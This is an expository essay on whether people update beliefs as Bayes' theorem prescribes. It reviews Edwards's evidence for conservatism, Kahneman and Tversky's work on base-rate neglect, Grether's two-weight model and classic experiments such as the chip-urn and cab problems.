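# Do people update their beliefs as Bayes' theorem requires? The evidence for conservatism and for base-rate neglect

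## Bayes' theorem as a standard for human judgement

Bayes' theorem, named after the eighteenth-century English statistician and Presbyterian minister Thomas Bayes, is the rule of probability theory for revising a belief in light of new evidence. It specifies how sure a person should be of a hypothesis after seeing the evidence, given how sure they were before and how well the evidence fits the hypothesis. Since the 1960s, psychologists have used it as a standard for human judgement. They give people a problem whose numbers determine the correct answer, ask for an intuitive estimate, and measure how far the estimate is from the correct answer.

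Two bodies of work grew out of this method, and they seem to contradict each other. In the 1960s Ward Edwards, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, and his students ran a long series of experiments comparing people's judgements with the theorem. Edwards (1968) concluded in *Conservatism in human information processing* that people change their opinions in an orderly way but by too little, a finding psychologists call conservatism. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1972) argued in *On the Psychology of Prediction* that people predict whatever best resembles their impression of the case, with little or no regard for how common each outcome was to begin with. This base-rate neglect can lead people to revise too much, because someone who forgets that a thing is rare will often accept it on slight evidence.

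### The theorem in odds form

The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the new evidence. When it comes from a frequency in a population, psychologists call it a base rate. The posterior is the probability of the same hypothesis after the evidence. What links them is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The theorem is simplest when prior and posterior take the form of odds, meaning the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% makes odds of 20 to 80, or 1/4. Then:

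posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. The chance that the hypothesis is true and the evidence turns up is the prior multiplied by the chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The chance that the hypothesis is false and the evidence turns up is the prior probability that it is false multiplied by the chance of the evidence if it is false. Dividing the first by the second gives the line above, and the overall probability of the evidence, which is often hard to calculate, cancels.

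Suppose it rains on 1 day in 5, and a forecast is right 3 times in 4, on wet and dry days alike. The prior odds of rain are 1/4. A forecast of rain comes on 75% of wet days and 25% of dry ones, so its likelihood ratio is 3. The posterior odds are 3 × 1/4 = 3/4. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so the probability of rain after a forecast of rain is 0.75/1.75, or 43%.

Counting days confirms this result, which may look low for a forecast that is right three times in four. If 20 days in 100 are wet, the forecaster announces rain on 15 of them and, wrongly, on 20 of the 80 dry days. Rain therefore follows 15 of the 35 announcements, or 43%. A forecast of dry weather has a likelihood ratio of 1/3, which lowers the chance of rain from 20% to 8%.

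The better the evidence, the less the prior matters. If the forecaster were right 99 times in 100, an announcement of rain would raise the probability to 96%, and the dry climate would hardly affect the answer. In the journal version of their paper, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) wrote that people may ignore the base rate only when they expect to be infallible.

Nobody disputes the theorem as mathematics. Edwards (1965), in *Human Processing of Equivocal Information*, a report to the US Air Force, called it elementary and noncontroversial. Its use as a standard for opinion, however, depends on what probabilities are taken to be. For a frequentist, a probability is a long-run relative frequency, and a single proposition, such as Edwards's example that the clouds on Venus hold much water vapour, has a probability of one or zero, if it has one at all. Edwards took the personalist view that a probability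 is the orderly judgement of a rational person, and on that view the theorem governs any revision of opinion. Many of the experiments avoid this disagreement because the experimenter picks the true hypothesis by a random draw, which makes the prior a frequency as well. Kahneman and Tversky judged people against the same odds form of the theorem, so the two camps agreed on the standard.

### Grether's two weights

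The theorem gives the right answer. To compare wrong answers, researchers also need a way to describe them, and the usual one comes from the economist David Grether. Grether (1980), in *Bayes Rule as a Descriptive Model*, restated the psychologists' prediction about base rates in terms of a more general model. In the notation of Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, a long review of this research, the model reads:

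posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^c × (prior odds)^d

Here c is the evidence weight and d is the prior weight. Both equal 1 for a person who follows Bayes' theorem. An exponent between 0 and 1 moves a ratio towards 1, the value that carries no information. An exponent of 0 makes the ratio exactly 1, so the evidence or prior has no effect on the judgement. An exponent above 1 moves the ratio further from 1.

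In the rain forecast example, setting c = 0.5 and d = 1 reduces the likelihood ratio from 3 to its square root, 1.73, which gives posterior odds of 0.43, or a probability of 30%. This person shows conservatism, having moved less than halfway from 20% to the correct 43%. A perfect Bayesian would give the same answer if the forecaster were right only 63% of the time. Edwards had already included this half of the model in a 1965 report. He described participants as raising the likelihood ratio to a power below one, but acknowledged that such a model was "far too crude to be plausible" as an account of their thinking.

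With c = 1 and d = 0, the prior has no effect, which is complete base-rate neglect. The posterior odds are then 3 and the answer is 75%, the same as the accuracy of the forecast. With c = d = 0.5, the odds are 1.73 × 0.5, or 0.87, and the answer is 46%.

| Weights | Chance of rain after a forecast of rain | Chance of rain after a forecast of dry weather |
|---|---|---|
| c = 1, d = 1 (Bayes' theorem) | 43% | 8% |
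| c = 0.5, d = 1 | 30% | 13% |
| c = 1, d = 0 | 75% | 25% |
| c = 0.5, d = 0.5 | 46% | 22% |

After a forecast of rain, the person in the bottom row is only three percentage points off. Underweighting the evidence lowers their estimate of the chance of rain and underweighting the dry climate raises it, so the errors almost cancel. After a forecast of dry weather, both errors raise the estimate, which is 22% when it should be 8%. That is higher than the 20% the person started from, so a forecast of dry weather has made them expect rain slightly more.

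When the evidence runs against the prior, as a forecast of rain does in a dry climate, base-rate neglect makes people revise too much and conservatism makes them revise too little, with the stronger bias setting the direction of the error. The two biases are commonly described this way, as in *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (Chan, Charness and colleagues, 2025), but the description fails when the evidence agrees with the prior. In that case, a person who ignores the prior ends up less certain than they should be. "Too much" and "too little" therefore describe a person's answer to a particular problem, while c and d describe what went into that answer.

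The weights are also separate, so a value of c below 1 does not determine d. In the bottom row, evidence and prior are in exactly the right balance but the answers are still wrong, although Benjamin observes that researchers sometimes talk as if only the balance mattered. Edwards's claim is mainly about c and Kahneman and Tversky's is about d, so both can be true of the same person at the same time.

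Experiments need careful design to separate the two weights. As Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022) point out in *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*, a single answer to a single problem cannot show whether the person misused the prior or the evidence. For example, an answer of 46% fits c = d = 0.5 and c = 1, d = 0.9 equally well. In the 1965 report, Edwards and his co-workers divided each participant's posterior odds by the stated prior odds and treated the result as the likelihood ratio the participant had used. This works only if d is 1, as they assumed. Otherwise, the method attributes every error to the participant's use of the evidence. Someone who ignored the climate in the rain example and answered 75% would appear to have read the forecast as four times stronger than it was.

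A second answer from the same person makes it possible to find both weights, provided they are the same for both answers. In the bottom row, the posterior odds are 0.87 after a forecast of rain and 0.29 after a forecast of dry weather. Multiplying these odds cancels the two likelihood ratios (3 and 1/3) and gives 1/4. This should equal the squared prior odds (1/16) raised to the power d, so d is 0.5. Dividing the first posterior odds by the second cancels the priors and gives 3. This should equal the first likelihood ratio divided by the second (9), raised to the power c, so c is also 0.5.

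Experimenters can also silence one weight altogether. If it rains on half of all days, the prior odds are 1, any power of 1 is still 1, and whatever error remains belongs to c. If the forecast is no better than a coin toss, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the error belongs to d. With many problems to hand, researchers take logarithms, which turn the model into a sum:

log posterior odds = c × log likelihood ratio + d × log prior odds

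They can then estimate both weights at once by ordinary linear regression, which is much of the reason the model is popular. There is no deeper reason to think the power form is right. *Coherent Distorted Beliefs* (2023), a theoretical paper, treats it as one case of a wider family in which a person distorts the priors by any function and the likelihoods by another. Benjamin likewise uses c and d only to describe answers and expects them to vary between kinds of problem.

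### What the standard assumes about the participant

An answer that differs from the one Bayes' theorem gives counts as a reasoning error only if the participant was working on the problem the experimenter had in mind. Mandel (2014), in *The psychology of Bayesian reasoning*, describes the usual task since the 1970s, in which participants read a hypothetical scenario with a base rate and one or two figures for how diagnostic the evidence is, and are expected to combine them into a posterior. The experimenter computes the correct answer from those figures, assuming that the participant believes them.

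A participant who doubts the stated base rate can give the same answer as one who underweights it. Howe and colleagues note that experimenters seldom measure participants' actual priors and assume that they match the stated base rate. Suppose a listener is told that it rains on 1 day in 5 but suspects that the figure is closer to 1 in 3. After a forecast of rain, this listener will say 60% if they reason perfectly. A person who accepts the stated figure but gives the prior a weight of 0.5 will also say 60%. The listener's answer differs from the expected one because their estimate of the base rate has shifted; uncertainty alone would not change the answer in this kind of problem. Chan and colleagues show that a Bayesian who is unsure which of several priors is right should answer as if their average were certain, so a listener who considers base rates of 10% and 30% equally likely should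 still say 43%.

Doubts about the evidence look like conservatism in the same way. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, model a person who thinks the signal may come from a source other than the advertised one, and who applies Bayes' theorem to the mixture of possible sources. Suppose a listener thinks the forecaster is equally likely to be as good as claimed or to be tossing a coin. This listener expects the forecast to be right 62.5% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.67 and an answer of 29%. The person with c = 0.5 said 30%, so no experimenter could tell the two apart from that one problem.

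Noor and Yang's analysis suggests a way to tell the two explanations apart. Under both Bayes' theorem and Grether's rule, only the ratio of the likelihoods matters. If the forecaster announces rain on only 3% of wet days and 1% of dry ones, the ratio is still 3, so the correct answer is still 43% and the person with c = 0.5 still says 30%. The distrustful listener's answer drops to 21%, barely above the base rate, because when the forecaster announces rain so rarely, an announcement is much more likely to have come from the coin. Noor and Yang compare this to a message from an acquaintance asking for money, where the oddity of the request is a reason to suspect a scam.

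When there are several pieces of evidence, the standard also assumes that the participant treats them as independent. If a second forecaster, also right 3 times in 4, announces rain too, multiplying both likelihood ratios gives odds of 3 × 3 × 1/4 = 9/4, a probability of 69%. But if the second forecaster merely repeats the first, the answer should stay at 43%. As Edwards's report states, the likelihoods multiply only if the pieces of evidence are independent of one another given each hypothesis. Experimenters who draw coloured chips from a bag satisfy this condition by putting each chip back before drawing the next, but participants may not see the draws as independent. Someone who half suspects a pattern will discount the later draws and look conservative. Edwards and a co-worker conceded a similar problem in one of their own studies, where people saw a series of numbers and judged their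 average. The participants had no reason to believe the numbers came from a process that stayed the same throughout.

Finally, experimenters see only the beliefs people report, which may differ from the ones they hold. Percentages make strong opinions look similar. Odds of 99 to 1 and 999 to 1 represent a tenfold difference in evidence but are less than one percentage point apart. Edwards worried that people avoid the ends of a scale, where they have no room left to move, which would make their answers too moderate even if their beliefs were sound. He and his colleagues also suspected that the stakes of a scenario could affect the estimates, since some of their tasks asked for the probability of an enemy attack. Paying for accuracy gives people a reason to report carefully, but it can also distort their answers. Chan and colleagues paid participants $3 for any answer within three percentage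 points of the correct one. Under that rule, an unsure participant does best to give the answer they think is most likely to fall within the margin, which may not be the average of what they believe.

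## Edwards's case that people revise too little

Edwards and his colleagues at Michigan first found conservatism in a complicated task. In an experiment Edwards reported in 1965, students played military analysts who judged whether points on a radar-like display came from enemy activity, friendly activity, meteors or an enemy decoy, with 48 probabilities displayed to guide them. They consistently rated likely hypotheses too low and unlikely ones too high. The difficulty of the task might have caused this, so the group looked for the simplest problem that still calls for Bayes' theorem and arrived at the bookbag-and-poker-chip experiment. Participants know the possible contents of two containers, watch an experimenter draw chips from one of them, and judge which one it is.

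### Eight red chips and four blue ones

Suppose one urn holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another holds 30% red and 70% blue. Someone picks an urn at random and draws eight red chips and four blue. How likely is it that this is the mostly red urn? The correct answer is 97%. Benjamin quotes the problem from Edwards's 1968 paper, where Edwards reported that most people's intuitive answer is about 70% or 80%.

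A red chip is 7/3 times as likely to come from the mostly red urn as from the other, so each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3, and each blue chip multiplies them by 3/7. A red chip and a blue chip therefore cancel. The sample has four more red chips than blue, so the likelihood ratio is (7/3)^4, or about 30. The prior odds are 1, so the posterior odds are also about 30, a probability of 97%.

The total number of chips drawn does not affect the result. Four red chips and no blue ones justify the same 97%, and so do 52 red and 48 blue. Kahneman and Tversky later remarked that this feels strange, because two red chips out of two seem much better evidence than 51 out of 100, although the surplus is two in both cases.

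A single red chip would justify an answer of 70%. Someone who gives that answer after seeing the twelve chips has treated a surplus of four red chips as if it were a surplus of one, which is an evidence weight (c) of 0.25. An answer of 80% implies a c of 0.41. Edwards offered a similar rule of thumb in 1968, that it takes two to five observations to move people as far as one observation should.

Five undergraduates in the 1965 report, who saw sequences of 20 chips and gave a new estimate after each chip, did no better. When the correct probability was above 99.9%, they said between 80% and 90%. Four of the five gave similar answers whenever the surplus was the same, so carelessness is not a good explanation for their low estimates.

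### What Phillips and Edwards varied

Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, ran three experiments to see what conservatism depends on. In the first they varied the priors, the number of chips and the chips' diagnosticity, meaning how strongly a single chip favours one bag over the other. The priors did not affect conservatism, although Benjamin reads the same experiment as early evidence that people underuse priors too. Conservatism also stayed constant as the chips accumulated, but it was weaker when each chip was less diagnostic, for example with 60:40 bags rather than 70:30 bags. Diagnosticity had made hardly any difference among the five students in the 1965 report, but almost every later study that varied it has found the same effect as Phillips and Edwards.

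Their second experiment tested whether paying participants for accuracy would remove the bias. Participants learned more when money was at stake and differed less from one another. Their estimates came closest to Bayes' theorem under a linear scheme, where payment rises in proportion to the probability placed on the correct bag. Phillips and Edwards called this scheme formally inappropriate because it rewards exaggeration. Someone who is 70% sure and says so can expect 58% of the maximum payment (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but by saying 100% they can expect 70%. Many participants did give estimates that were too extreme, so the average came close to Bayes' theorem partly because exaggeration offset conservatism. Estimates were more conservative under logarithmic and quadratic schemes, which pay best for an honest answer.

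The third experiment varied the response scale, and estimates were closest to Bayesian when people stated odds on a logarithmic scale. In a study in the 1965 report, three groups totaling 15 students saw chips from 70:30 bags. One group divided 100 washers between two pegs to show their probabilities, another stated odds aloud, and the third set a pointer on a logarithmic scale of odds. The washer group answered as a Bayesian would if the bags were 55:45, the spoken-odds group as if they were 56:44, and the pointer group as if they were 57:43. The response scale made a difference, but most of the conservatism remained in all three groups.

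Later work does not support the claim that conservatism stays constant as data accumulate. Benjamin found nine papers in which sample size varied while the rest of the problem stayed fixed, and c fell as the sample grew in all nine. Differences in procedure could explain some of the disagreement. Phillips and Edwards showed their chips one at a time, and a person who gives every chip the same reduced weight will have the same c after 20 chips as after two. In many of the later studies, participants saw the whole sample at once. But c also fell in the one-at-a-time experiments that varied the number of chips, including one that Phillips and Edwards published with William Hays in the same year.

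### Misjudging how samples behave

By the end of the 1960s, conservatism was well established in the laboratory and researchers were arguing about its cause. In a Michigan dissertation, *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference*, Du Charme (1969) reviewed the two leading explanations, misperception and misaggregation, and argued instead for response bias.

The misperception account holds that people apply Bayes' theorem correctly to the wrong likelihoods. In Edwards's problem, a sample of twelve chips contains eight red ones 23% of the time if it comes from the mostly red urn and 0.8% of the time if it comes from the mostly blue urn. Someone who guesses 15% and 5% gets a likelihood ratio of 3 and an answer of 75%, despite updating correctly. On this account, people's sampling distributions, the probabilities they attach to each possible sample, are too flat, so they expect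 the two urns to produce more similar results than they do.

Cameron Peterson, Du Charme and Edwards tested this in 1968 with 24 undergraduates, in a study that Benjamin describes. The students first judged which bag each possible sample of three, five or eight chips came from, when 60%, 70% or 80% of the chips in a bag were one colour. They then estimated how often each bag would produce each sample. These estimates were nearly right for samples of three, but too flat for samples of five and flatter still for samples of eight. When the researchers put the students' estimates into Bayes' theorem, the results closely matched their earlier judgements, except for a few very rare samples. Gloria Wheeler and Lee Roy Beach found the same match that year with 17 participants who bet on which urn a sample had come from. As feedback improved the participants' estimates of the sampling distributions,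 their revisions improved too.

Both studies were small, and Edwards had a more basic objection, which Du Charme reports. To estimate how often an urn yields eight red chips in twelve, a person must already combine what twelve separate chips imply. If people are bad at combining, they will be equally bad at it in both tasks, and their answers will agree anyway. Misperception is also hard to reconcile with the finding that people revise slightly too little even after one observation, on average across the experiments Benjamin reviewed. For misperception to explain this, people who know an urn is 70% red would have to put the chance of drawing a red chip below 70%. Benjamin knows of no direct evidence on this but considers it implausible.

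### Failing to combine the evidence

Edwards thought that the main cause of conservatism was probably misaggregation, meaning that people understand each piece of evidence by itself but cannot combine the pieces. The best evidence for this comes from experiments in which people judge how strongly each item favours a hypothesis and a computer combines their judgements using Bayes' theorem. If people were conservative because they misread each item, the computer's results would be conservative too.

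Edwards (1966), in *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems*, compared such a system with three alternatives in a large simulation of military intelligence and judged it at least twice as efficient as the next best. The simulation had no correct answer, so it could not show how much certainty the reports justified. A smaller laboratory experiment in the same report did have a correct answer. In that experiment, the odds the computer calculated from people's judgements were far better than the posterior odds people gave directly. The computer's odds were about as close to the correct odds as one could hope, though sometimes too extreme and sometimes not extreme enough. Du Charme lists several more studies with the same outcome, in settings that include medical diagnosis, and calls their agreement impressive.

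In the chip experiments, estimates of c were about the same whatever mix of red and blue chips had turned up. Edwards also argued that this is easy to explain if people combine evidence by a rule with a fixed discount, but harder to explain as misperception.

The divided-work experiments are weaker evidence for conservatism than they appear. Benjamin points out that people may be unsure of the likelihood ratios they report, or may report them with error, and in either case multiplying their best guesses does not give the answer they should have reached. Multiplying is also correct only if the items of evidence are independent, so an analyst who rightly gives less weight to a report that overlaps with another looks conservative compared with the computer.

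Du Charme also objected that bad combining does not explain why people end up with too little certainty rather than too much, or why they are more conservative when the chips are more diagnostic. Single chips are another problem for Edwards's view. With even prior odds, the only combining to do after one chip is to multiply by 1. Du Charme cited three experiments in which people's first revision was nearly optimal, which fits Edwards's view, but Benjamin's larger collection shows slight conservatism after one chip, which is evidence against it. Benjamin counts that finding in Edwards's favour because a formula with c below 1 can accommodate it, but difficulty in combining cannot be the reason for it.

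### Reluctance to give extreme answers

Du Charme's explanation was that people reason well but have trouble reporting extreme odds. His participants saw numbers drawn from one of two overlapping bell curves and stated the odds on which curve was the source. Their revisions were close to optimal within one log unit of even odds, which is between 1 to 10 and 10 to 1 in the base-10 logarithms of the earlier Michigan work. Beyond that range they revised too little. This explanation accounts for several facts that were hard to explain with the other theories. A first chip seldom justifies extreme odds, so people handle it well. Larger samples and more diagnostic chips warrant extreme odds more often, so they produce more conservatism.

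When Du Charme changed the prior odds, the range in which people revised well shifted to centre on the new starting point. If people had merely disliked large numbers, they would have stopped at the same odds wherever they started. Du Charme therefore left open whether people were reluctant to give large numbers or to move far from their starting odds.

Reluctance to be extreme cannot be the whole explanation. If people only compressed their final answers, they would give the same response to two problems with the same correct posterior. But in an experiment that Benjamin cites, Dale Griffin and Tversky kept the surplus at three chips and got less confident answers from larger samples. People also remain conservative when they state odds, which have no ceiling at 100%, instead of probabilities.

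### Distrust of the experimenter

All three explanations treat conservatism as a mistake in the participant's thinking or reporting. Corner, Harris and Hahn (2010), in *Conservatism in Belief Revision and Participant Skepticism*, suggested that participants might be right to doubt the evidence. Experimenters often did not draw chips at random. They could tell the colours apart by touch and pick the one they wanted. In the 15-student study, Edwards's team had recorded the sequences in advance and presented the chips as if drawing them on the spot.

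Corner and colleagues treat the experimenter as a witness who reports the result of a random draw and is sometimes wrong. In their simulation the report is correct 60% of the time, so the experimenter reports a 70:30 bag's main colour only 54% of the time (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4). A perfect Bayesian therefore treats it as a 54:46 bag, which is very close to the 55:45 of Edwards's washer group. Edwards himself had remarked that his participants behaved as though they did not believe what the experimenter said about the bags. In the 70:30 problem, a person who thinks the reports are right two times in three should answer about 75%, in the middle of the usual range.

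The simulation reproduces the main findings of Phillips and Edwards, but the match is weaker than this suggests. Conservatism is greater for 70:30 bags than for 60:40 ones, as they found, but only slightly, since c works out at 0.19 for the first and 0.20 for the second. The simulation also makes c constant however many chips appear, because each chip gets the same discount. Corner and colleagues count this as a success, but c was later found to fall with sample size, which counts against this version of the idea.

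Noor and Yang's model of September 2026 does better here because it makes trust depend on what the person sees, as with the forecaster who seldom announces rain. They prove that the person's answer always lies between the prior and the Bayesian posterior if the alternative source the person has in mind carries no information about the hypotheses. They also show that no alternative source can make a person overreact to surprising signals in every situation. Distrust therefore gives a reason for errors to lean towards caution, a reason Du Charme had found missing from the older theories.

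There is still little direct evidence that participants distrust the information they are given. Corner and colleagues acknowledged that their account needed a test, and proposed letting participants draw the chips themselves to see whether conservatism disappears. Noor and Yang cite a 2026 experiment by Hu in which 95% of participants behaved as though they were not completely confident in the information, but this behavior does not establish that they had doubts. Edwards described his students in almost the same terms, yet believed that their real trouble was combining the evidence.

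### Kahneman and Tversky's card decks

Everyone in this debate assumed that people revise their beliefs in a roughly Bayesian way, but by too little. Kahneman and Tversky rejected this assumption in their 1972 paper *Subjective Probability*. They proposed that people judge a sample by its most salient feature, such as its proportion of red chips, and ignore its size.

They tested this with hypothetical problems about two decks of cards. In one deck, 2/3 of the cards carry one mark and 1/3 carry another; in the other deck, the proportions are reversed. Someone has picked a deck at random and drawn some cards, 2/3 of which carry the first deck's more common mark. Separate groups of participants saw samples of different sizes.

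| Cards drawn | Bayes' theorem | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 80% | 68% |
| 8 and 4 | 94% | 70% |
| 40 and 20 | over 99.99% | 70% |

The answers hardly changed as the surplus rose from two cards to twenty. Changing the decks to 5/6 and 1/6 made no difference either, with the median at 70% for all three samples. When Kahneman and Tversky instead kept the surplus fixed and raised the proportion, people became more confident. They concluded that people are not Bayesians at all, not even conservative ones. On this view, a person who sees eight red chips in twelve says about 70% because two thirds of the chips are red, and the answer looks like cautious updating only because the correct figure is higher.

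Edwards already had data that suggested this. In the 60:40 sessions of the 15-student study, seven of the ten students who stated odds gave the ratio of red to blue chips they had seen. Edwards and his co-author, Mary Ann Swain, judged the data ambiguous and left them out of the analysis. Evans and Dusoir later asked students whether 8 heads in 10 tosses or 70 heads in 100 was stronger evidence that a coin favours heads. More than two thirds chose the 8 in 10, although heads outnumber tails by only 6 there and by 40 in the 100 tosses.

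Indifference to sample size does not by itself prove that people are not Bayesian, as a calculation with Noor and Yang's formula shows. Suppose a Bayesian thinks there is an even chance that the experimenter made up the sample, and that a made-up sample is equally likely to have any possible count. For the decks of 2/3 and 1/3, this Bayesian should answer 68%, 77% and 88%, which rises far more slowly than the standard answers. The answers for the decks of 5/6 and 1/6 are harder to explain this way. A sample of 40 and 20 would be surprising from either deck, so the same Bayesian should conclude that it was probably made up and answer 51%, whereas Kahneman and Tversky's participants answered 70%.

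Their results are nevertheless starker than most. Some people do report the sample proportion, including about two fifths of the participants in one 1972 experiment that Benjamin cites. But in most other studies, including Griffin and Tversky's, people become more confident when the sample is larger or the containers are more diagnostic. Both effects are smaller than Bayes' theorem requires, so these studies also show conservatism.

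## Kahneman and Tversky's case that people neglect base rates

In the card-deck problems, both decks were equally likely at the start, so the answers could not show how people treat unequal priors. But if people judge probability by resemblance, which Kahneman and Tversky called representativeness, they should also make errors when the priors are unequal. How closely a person resembles a typical librarian does not depend on how many librarians there are, so anyone who judges by resemblance alone will ignore the base rate.

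Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, illustrate base-rate neglect with a Mr X who is meticulous, introverted, meek and solemn. People decide whether he is a librarian or a farmer by comparing him with their picture of each, and he resembles their picture of a librarian. Farmers far outnumber librarians, which should count heavily in the judgment, but people neglect this because it does not affect how closely he resembles a farmer.

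Kahneman and Tversky tested this with a sketch of a graduate student called Tom W., an orderly, rather mechanical young man with little sympathy for other people. One group ranked nine fields of study by how similar Tom was to a typical student in each, 114 psychology graduate students ranked the fields by how likely he was to be in each, and a third group estimated the fields' sizes. The likelihood ranking was almost identical to the similarity ranking, with a correlation of 0.97, while its correlation with estimated size was −0.65. More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom more likely to study computer science than humanities or education, although the third group had put humanities and education at about three times the size. The psychology students were told that the sketch came from projective personality tests, and they expected predictions from such tests to be right only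 23% of the time.

### Engineers and lawyers

The people who judged Tom W. had to supply the base rates from their own knowledge. In their next study, Kahneman and Tversky stated the base rates. They told 85 people that psychologists had written descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and that five of these descriptions, chosen at random, would follow. Another 86 people read the same five descriptions but were told that the pool held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Half of each group estimated the probability that each man was an engineer, and the other half estimated the probability that he was a lawyer. The choice of question made no difference, so Kahneman and Tversky combined the answers and reported them all as the probability that the man was an engineer. One of the descriptions was of Jack, a careful, conservative father of four who liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

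Nobody knows how strongly a fondness for carpentry indicates that a man is an engineer, but the design doesn't require this knowledge. The likelihood ratio for Jack is the same for both groups, so it cancels when one group's posterior odds are divided by the other's. This leaves the ratio of the prior odds, 70/30 divided by 30/70, or 5.44. If the group told there are 30 engineers gives a man a 50% chance of being an engineer, the group told there are 70 should give him 84%.

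The average answers were 50% in the group with 30 engineers and 55% in the group with 70. The difference was statistically reliable but tiny. Treating these averages as two answers about the same man gives a prior weight (d) of about 0.12.

The participants had noticed the base rates. When Kahneman and Tversky asked about a man drawn from the pool and gave no description, the median answers were 30% and 70%, as they should have been. They also wrote a deliberately uninformative description of Dick, who was 30, married without children, able, motivated and well liked by his colleagues. The likelihood ratio for this description is about 1, so the answers should again have been 30% and 70%. The median was 50% in both groups, which shows complete neglect of the base rates.

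The finding about Dick has not held up as well as the rest of the study. In *Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (1981), a later review of the evidence, Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that one pair of researchers had found people relying entirely on the base rate under apparently similar conditions. In most experiments, the worthless description led people to give the base rate less weight, but not to ignore it.

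A more serious objection concerns the random draw. The base rate matters only if someone really picked the descriptions at random from the pool, and in fact Kahneman and Tversky had composed them to fit stereotypes. A participant who noticed how neatly Jack matched the popular image of an engineer had some reason to disbelieve the story. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, repeated the study with 97 students in Constance. Half of them read that the draw was random. The others drew a folded sheet from an urn themselves, after seeing how many of the ten sheets bore an E for engineer. (There was a trick here too, since every sheet in a given urn carried the same description.)

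| Study | 30% engineers | 70% engineers | Implied d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahneman and Tversky, draw described | 50% | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gigerenzer and colleagues, draw described | 47% | 57% | 0.23 |
| Gigerenzer and colleagues, draw witnessed | 44% | 61% | 0.41 |

Watching the draw clearly helped, but the students' answers differed by 17 percentage points between the two pools, while a Bayesian's would have differed by 27 or 28. Gigerenzer and colleagues ran a second experiment on soccer matches, where people are used to revising their expectations, and could not distinguish the students' answers from Bayesian ones. They concluded that representativeness is not a general habit of mind, and that whether people use it depends on a problem's content and presentation.

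Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, replied that even the students who drew the sheets fell short of Bayes' theorem, and that people had underweighted base rates in several other experiments where they did the sampling themselves, such as by drawing numbered balls from a bingo cage. They accepted that base rates have more influence when they come after the description or vary from question to question. They fairly concluded that people generally underweight stated base rates but do not ignore them, which is a much milder claim than the "little or no regard" of 1972. Jonathan Koehler had reached a similar conclusion that year in a critical review, *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, where he wrote that people nearly always give base rates some weight and that how much depends on the task.

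### The cab problem

The cab problem states every number, which avoids arguments about what participants read into a personality sketch. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 version, 85% of the cabs in a city are Green and 15% are Blue. A cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night, and a witness identifies it as Blue. The court tests the witness under the same conditions and finds that the witness names each colour correctly 80% of the time. Participants then estimate the probability that the cab was Blue.

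The prior odds that the cab is Blue are 15/85 and the likelihood ratio is 80/20, so the posterior odds are 12/17, a probability of 41%. Counting cabs gives the same result. Out of 100 cabs, the witness would call 12 of the 15 Blue ones Blue and 17 of the 85 Green ones Blue. Only 12 of those 29 identifications are right, so the cab is still more likely to be Green.

The usual answer is 80%. When the problem doesn't mention a witness, almost everyone answers 15%, so people do know to use the base rate when they have no other evidence.

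Bar-Hillel's *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (1977), which she developed into a well-known 1980 journal article, used Kahneman and Tversky's original colours, with 85% of the cabs Blue and a witness who says Green, so the correct answer was still 41%. Of her 52 participants, 36% answered 80%, which was also the median answer, and only about 10% came close to 41%. Most people in her wider study were applicants to the Hebrew University who met the problems in their entrance exam, so they had good reason to try. The result held when she changed the order of the information, the colours or the wording, including in a version with no figures, where "most" cabs were Blue and the witness was "rarely" mistaken.

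The witness's 80% accuracy is an average over "Blue" and "Green" identifications. In Bar-Hillel's version of the problem, 68 of every 71 "Blue" identifications would be correct, but only 12 of every 29 "Green" ones, and the problem is about a "Green" identification. Bar-Hillel saw that 80% is a tempting answer because a witness who is right 80% of the time seems to have an 80% chance of being right in this case.

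The cab problem is hard to interpret as evidence because two different errors lead to the same answer, 80%. People will give this answer if they ignore the base rate but use the likelihood ratio properly. They will also give it if they repeat the witness's accuracy, mistaking the probability of the testimony given the colour for the probability of the colour given the testimony. The answers match because the witness is equally accurate on both colours.

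Bar-Hillel's suicide problem separates neglect of the base rate from repetition of a figure in the problem. It says that 80% of young adults are married and 20% are single, and that the percentage of suicides is three times as high among single people. It then asks how many of 100 suicides were single. The prior odds are 1/4 and the likelihood ratio is 3, so the posterior odds are 3/4 and the answer is 43. Of 37 participants, 16 answered 75, which doesn't appear in the problem but follows from the likelihood ratio if the base rate is ignored. Answers were much the same when Bar-Hillel stated the suicide rates as 5% and 15% of deaths, which suggests that participants hadn't simply misread "percentage" as "number", a reading that would make 75 correct.

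Neither problem involves judging how well a person fits a stereotype, so representativeness cannot be the whole explanation for base-rate neglect. Tversky and Kahneman agreed that the neglect extends beyond judgments of representativeness.

### Base rates that people do use

Tversky and Kahneman also tried a version of the cab problem in which the two companies are the same size, but Green cabs are involved in 85% of the city's cab accidents and Blue cabs in 15%. The correct answer is still 41%, but people's answers changed considerably. They varied widely, with a median of 60%, between the witness's accuracy and the correct answer. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people use a base rate when it suggests a cause. A company with most of the accidents presumably has reckless drivers, which is a reason to suspect any one of its cabs, whereas the number of cabs a company owns gives no such reason.

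The psychologist Icek Ajzen had found the same contrast in 1977, in an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman describe. Participants judged the probability that a student had passed an exam. The judged probability was 34 percentage points higher when 75% of the class had passed, which suggests an easy exam, than when 75% had failed. It was only 12 points higher when an interviewer had deliberately picked a sample with 75% passes rather than 75% failures.

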